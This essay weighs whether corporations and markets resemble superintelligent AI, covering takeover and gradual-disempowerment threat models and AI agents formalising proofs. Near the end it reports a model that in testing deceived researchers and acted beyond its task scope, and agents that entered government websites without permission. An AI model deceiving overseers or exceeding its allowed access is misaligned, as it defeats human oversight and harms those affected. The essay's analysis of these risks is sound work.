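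Rivals of equal strength restrain a company, but they do not restrain the economy as a whole, because competition drives it. In this respect the economy is closer than a company to the AI that safety researchers fear. However, an economy cannot look ahead or hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. A company can do this to some extent, and safety researchers fear that a superintelligence would do it very well.

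### Markets and models as information processors

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, think it is a mistake to treat either markets or current AI models as agents. Shalizi joked in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity had already happened and was called the industrial revolution. It produced markets and bureaucracies with "an implacable drive" to expand. He chose "drive" because "purpose" seemed too human for systems that calculate constantly but are not intelligent in any familiar sense.

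Farrell and Shalizi (2023) applied this idea to language models in *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an essay for The Economist. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, bred as a servant, that rebels against its makers. Some people in the AI industry had used it to depict what lies behind a friendly chatbot. Farrell and Shalizi replied that people had been living with such monsters for a long time. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), Farrell gives the example of a car battery manufacturer, which needs to know the price of lithium but not how it is mined. The price omits nearly everything about mining but is a summary the manufacturer can use. Government categories summarise citizens in a similar way, and language models summarise what people have written. Farrell says none of these systems can make choices on its own behalf. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi includes the corporation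 among them, but notes that corporations and markets operate through living people, while a language model takes in only what people have produced.

Farrell and Shalizi took the argument to the journal *Science* with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) wrote that large models have no conception of truth and that making them bigger would not turn them into intelligent agents, though they accepted that some other artificial system might become one. Farrell and Shalizi kept to this position in a 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, writing that existing AI, like markets and bureaucracies, lacks anything one could reasonably call intentionality.

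The lack of intentions matters less to the comparison with capital than Farrell and Shalizi suggest. Alchian's travellers end up on the right road without anyone intending it, and a system with an "implacable drive" to expand is very close to M–C–M′. Farrell and Shalizi's view is more useful as a warning against assuming that a market or a model has an agent's other abilities, such as making plans. Whether AI models have those abilities is now a question of what they do when people set them to work for weeks.

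### Dozens of agents in 24 days

One such project finished in October 2026. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote its proof in more than 500 articles, some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The agents produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors.

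The agents had the original proof in front of them, so their 24 days can't fairly be compared with the decades that proof took. Fermat's Last Theorem allows a fairer comparison. In September Anthropic reported that dozens of its Claude agents had formalised the theorem's proof in 11 days, a job that people had expected to take years. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, one mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same work. Two of the advantages on Arbital's list, speed and running many copies, are therefore no longer hypothetical, at least for this kind of task.

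But a proof, like the design of an airliner, can be divided among many workers. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the system divided the classification into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. For Fermat's Last Theorem, researchers at DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped to build a platform that arranged the proof as a tree of linked statements, so that agents could work on different branches at once. These agents worked within something like a firm's division of labour, whereas the copies of Arbital's maximiser would cooperate perfectly. Lean can also confirm that a proof is correct even if no manager understands it. This removes the difficulty that limits Miles's firm, but nothing equivalent exists for a business strategy.

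The project went beyond copying, though, and found 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The repair needed a new theorem, which Huxiu says the system proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the field, using a theory that Solomon had published in 1976. Farrell and colleagues could fairly point out that the agents drew on a huge store of human work, but finding a mistake in that work and proving a new theorem to get round it is hard to describe as summarising.

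The other items on Arbital's list look different. Axiom's staff gave the agents their goal, and nothing in the project suggests that the agents had another. Axiom also had competition, since Anthropic had finished a comparable project only weeks before. This is weak evidence about the future, but for now AI developers have capable rivals, as ordinary companies do.

Axiom is also a corporation. Miles left companies that use AI out of his comparison to avoid comparing AI with something that already contained it. One of his main reasons for thinking that governments could keep companies under control was that companies are slow. But a company whose agents write 1.8 million lines a day is no longer as slow as its staff, at least in that part of its work.

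## Does the comparison weaken the case for fearing AI, or strengthen it?

People draw opposite conclusions from the partial likeness between corporations and AI. Some infer that the fear of AI is really a fear of capitalism and can be set aside, or that it distracts from the harm corporations already do. Others ask why AI should end in catastrophe when corporations have not. The comparison can also support the fear, if corporations have stayed within limits because they need people and an economy run by AI would not need them.

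### Fear as projection

Chiang explained the fear psychologically, saying that billionaires imagined a ruthless AI because they were ruthless themselves. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, replied on Slate Star Codex that he hesitates to make this diagnosis even of a patient unless he knows the person very well. He described amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she is the one who hates them, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Even a correct explanation of why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false.

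Alexander accepted the comparison itself, classing corporations and future superintelligences, along with evolution, as non-human optimisers. Such a system can contain full knowledge of human values and still not act on it. Facebook's employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expected a superintelligence to be in a similar position. If so, the insight that Chiang found missing might not help, because a strawberry-picking AI could understand that nobody wanted the Earth covered in strawberries and continue anyway.

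He rejected the use of the likeness as evidence against the danger. A fusion power plant would resemble a star in many ways, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. If anything, stars are evidence that engineers could, since they prove that fusion works. Similarly, a corporation that disregards what people value makes it easier to believe that an AI could do the same.

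Alexander also disputed the history, tracing the worry to Bostrom at Oxford and to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He said that the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking took it up before the technology billionaires did. Yudkowsky had closer ties to Silicon Valley than this suggests, because his institute moved there in 2005 and took money from the investor Peter Thiel. But Alexander's argument does not depend on the dates. He pointed out that Hollywood celebrities campaign against global warming, and that their industry's bad behaviour is not evidence about the climate.

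Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One, komponisto, wrote that Chiang's subject was capitalism, and that Chiang was calling it dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous. This could count against the danger of AI only if capitalism were safe, and Chiang believes the opposite. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that the fear of AI reflected no real threat, and he supported this with his remark about the benevolent genie and the mathematician. Other readers replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, there is no reason to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Even the mathematician, they said, could prove better theorems with a bigger brain, and might use the atoms in people's bodies to build one.

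### Corporations as the real danger

Arbital concludes that calling corporations superintelligences applies an alarming word to something that lacks most of the properties that make superintelligence alarming. It calls the claim that superintelligences are no more dangerous than corporations a "harmless supernova fallacy", comparable to arguing that a supernova is manageable because people have lived with hydrogen bombs. It also considers it "derailing" to say that corporations are the real danger without first showing that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently improbable. Chiang did try to show that it was improbable, but he relied partly on the example of a robot that could not scramble eggs.

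Arbital's objection works against someone who is changing the subject, but less well against someone who thinks the two subjects are connected, as one of Alexander's readers did in 2018. He expected the builders of a dangerous AI to be companies that cared about little except money, so he saw Chiang's worry about capitalism as part of the AI problem, and perhaps the main part.

The journalist Garrison Lovely developed this view in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. He begins with eminent people who seem untroubled by AI replacing humanity. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, had reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton had said that "we should not resist succession". Friends on the left told Lovely that capitalism was the real misaligned superintelligence, but this did not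 reassure him. He takes the risk of extinction seriously and argues that the pursuit of profit makes it harder to control. An obedient AI that could do any job would be an employer's ideal worker, with no wages and no union. By the time it was powerful enough to threaten anyone, it would also be so valuable that switching it off would be like trying to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

The profit motive cannot be the whole explanation. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet it built nuclear and biological weapons and let anthrax escape from a laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979. Rival states would have reasons to race for powerful AI under any economic system. Profit adds a further problem, because shareholders can gain from a risk that falls mostly on other people. Suppose a company worth £1 trillion can earn £20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing £10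 trillion of damage. The expected damage is £100 billion. But the shareholders can lose no more than the £1 trillion the company is worth, so their expected loss is only £10 billion, and the release looks profitable to them.

In August 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders tried to sort AI's problems into those that come from the technology and those that come from capitalism, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*. They give the example of an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give her more time with each patient, or her managers could give her five times as many patients and dismiss four of her colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives determine which one happens. Schneier and Sanders cite Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions trained on licensed data using hydropower,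 as proof that AI can be developed under other incentives. They want taxes on AI profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and company duties to more than the majority shareholders, but they do not want to slow AI down.

A reader objected in the comments that some abilities are dangerous whoever has them. Cheap hacking, and perhaps soon help with biological weapons, would not become safe under a better economic system, and models that anyone can download make such abilities harder to contain. The objection is strong, because antitrust law would help the doctor but do nothing about the hacker. Schneier and Sanders also leave out the problem that worries safety researchers most, a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it.

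Their example of flattery shows how hard it is to sort the problems. They list it as a technological problem, then explain that developers train models to please users. The fault is in the model, but part of the cause is commercial, so a remedy aimed at only the model or only the commercial cause might fail.

### An argument that proves too much

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, made the most careful attempt to use corporations against the case for fearing AI. Her 2022 article, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, concerns existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. She sets out the usual argument in three steps:

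1. Advanced AI systems will probably pursue goals, because systems that do so are economically useful.
2. Those goals will probably be disastrous for humanity, because people don't know how to specify everything they value, and a goal can be useful for a while before it does serious harm.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future, either rapidly or by accumulating power and resources.

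Grace then replaces "AI" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals such as "maximise company revenue", which is useful for a while, but a firm that gained enough influence could pursue it in ways that blatantly harm society. Corporations also do things far beyond any individual's ability. The argument therefore seems to imply that they will destroy humanity or take control of its future, but few people expect that. Grace grants that corporations cause real problems, though she thinks people and organised groups can keep those problems more or less under control. If the argument leads to a false conclusion about corporations, it must be missing something.

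Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the argument about AI then has to mention these limits, and its defenders have to show that AI will be different. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list she helped write for AI Impacts in 2024, makes the same point.

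Some readers disputed that corporations are safe. One commented that some corporations could obviously threaten humanity if left unchecked, and that people worried about the climate might think they already do. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, argues that Grace chose the wrong organisations. The strongest are governments, which have built large nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Corporations might have built arsenals too if governments had let them. But no government has ruled everybody or lasted for ever, so the post leaves open whether governments' record supports or undermines the argument about AI. It does show that corporations' record is mild partly because stronger organisations restrain them, and a superintelligence might have nothing to restrain it.

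Another reader replied to AI Impacts by quoting the sentence about corporations and adding only a link to Arbital's page. That page lists the kind of differences Grace asked for, such as speed and perfect copying. But each difference is a claim about future AI that needs its own evidence, and Grace doubts that greater intelligence always wins. She imagines superintelligent systems that try to raise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. In her scenario, people buy huge amounts from Amazon and wonder whether it is too much, but the systems never find that killing everyone is the best way to increase sales.

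Grace still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* calls the usual case "suggestive but not watertight". Her substitution of corporations for AI supports that verdict by showing that a bad goal and more ability than any individual has are not enough for catastrophe. The risk from AI therefore depends on what has restrained corporations and whether it would also restrain AI.

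### When the economy no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) answer this question without assuming that a superintelligence seizes power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without people. The second protection is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

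| System | What it needs from people | How the need protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work, and spending out of wages | Firms make what workers can buy |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and general compliance | Rulers invest in education and concede rights, and soldiers can refuse orders |
| Culture | People to hold ideas and pass them on | An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them |

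Kulveit and colleagues use coffee as their example for the economy. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work mostly out of self-interest, and the customer gets coffee because she has money, which she has because somebody needs her work too. If AI could do nearly every job more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge of decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. Wages would no longer be households' main source of money, and production would shift towards whoever had the money instead. The early stages could look good. In their simplified model, wages rise while automation advances and then collapse before it is complete.

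Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, a remedy similar to the Danish model Chiang recommended, would make the state responsible for people's welfare just as it loses its own reasons to care about them. They point to rentier states, which live on oil revenue rather than taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. A government that depends on its people's work has to keep them productive and reasonably willing, but if it handed out the proceeds of AI instead, it would have leverage over them, and with automated police and soldiers it would have less to fear from a revolt.

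Companies would meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion in favour of more automation. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. This could happen even if no AI deceived anyone and each did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

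This reverses Grace's argument. Humanity has survived corporations partly because they consist of people, sell to people and answer to states that need people. Kulveit and colleagues cite an earlier paper by D. Leggett, who described corporations as machines that enforce "a singleness of purpose" and can be legally obliged to harm human welfare where regulation is weak. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would pursue the same incentives more effectively while the main restraint on those incentives weakened. If so, the record of corporations is poor evidence about what happens once people are unnecessary.

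Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story contains hardly any conflict. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes things worse but ignore feedback that would slow the process. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and the prospect of powerful AI could likewise set off mass movements and political upheaval before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". He therefore thinks the future has many more possible paths than a steady slide into powerlessness.

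The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and they explain why they expect resistance to fail. But they say much less about when people would resist. On their own account, firms and states depend on people until the process is well advanced, so opposition would be strongest early, when a strike could still stop a business. The factory laws of Marx's time are a mixed precedent. Parliament limited working hours, which is the kind of restraint Jedlička has in mind, but owners responded by running the machines faster.

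Marx would have disagreed with Kulveit and colleagues that the need for labour keeps the economy roughly aligned with people's interests. In his account, capital needs workers as the source of surplus value, which is why it employs them for as long and as intensively as it can. This need gave factory workers a wage and the power to strike, but it did not make factories serve their interests.

They also disagree about what full automation would do to capital. On Marx's theory, an economy with no workers would yield no surplus value, so full automation would be a crisis for capital as well as for workers. Kulveit and colleagues assume no such limit, and describe an economy that keeps growing while almost all of its activity serves AI operations, such as building ever larger computing infrastructure. If most economists are right to reject Marx's theory of value, the comparison with capital is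 more frightening, because M–C–M′ could continue with machines as both buyers and sellers, and nothing inside the circuit would stop it.

### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The case is awkward for anyone who thinks the danger lies only in companies or only in machines. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability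 against unauthorised behaviour.

These faults were the model's own, since OpenAI had not asked it to deceive the company's staff and had nothing to gain from the deception. The case does not fit Chiang's McKinsey comparison, in which an obedient AI does harm because its client wants something harmful. Nor does it fit the idea that fears of disobedient AI are only fears of capitalism. But the commercial target was also relevant, because customers pay for an agent that keeps going without help, and such an agent may also be more likely to ignore a limit on what it is allowed to do.

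OpenAI's decision also counts against treating every company as a paperclip maximiser. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work days after its rival Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Beaumont reports that the week before the cancellation, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models, to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A firm that only raced would not have paused twice and then held back a finished model. People inside the company saw a problem and objected, as Arbital's argument would predict.

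It is less clear how much restraint this shows. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so customers still had new products. It had also just disclosed that some of its agents had entered government websites without permission, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A careful profit-seeker might have made the same choice to protect its reputation.

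The GPT-6.1 Astra case is least informative about gradual disempowerment. Researchers could catch the model because it misbehaved in a test, and one company could decide not to release it. An AI that did its job perfectly and made another thousand employees unnecessary would pass the same test, and OpenAI would have no reason to hold it back.
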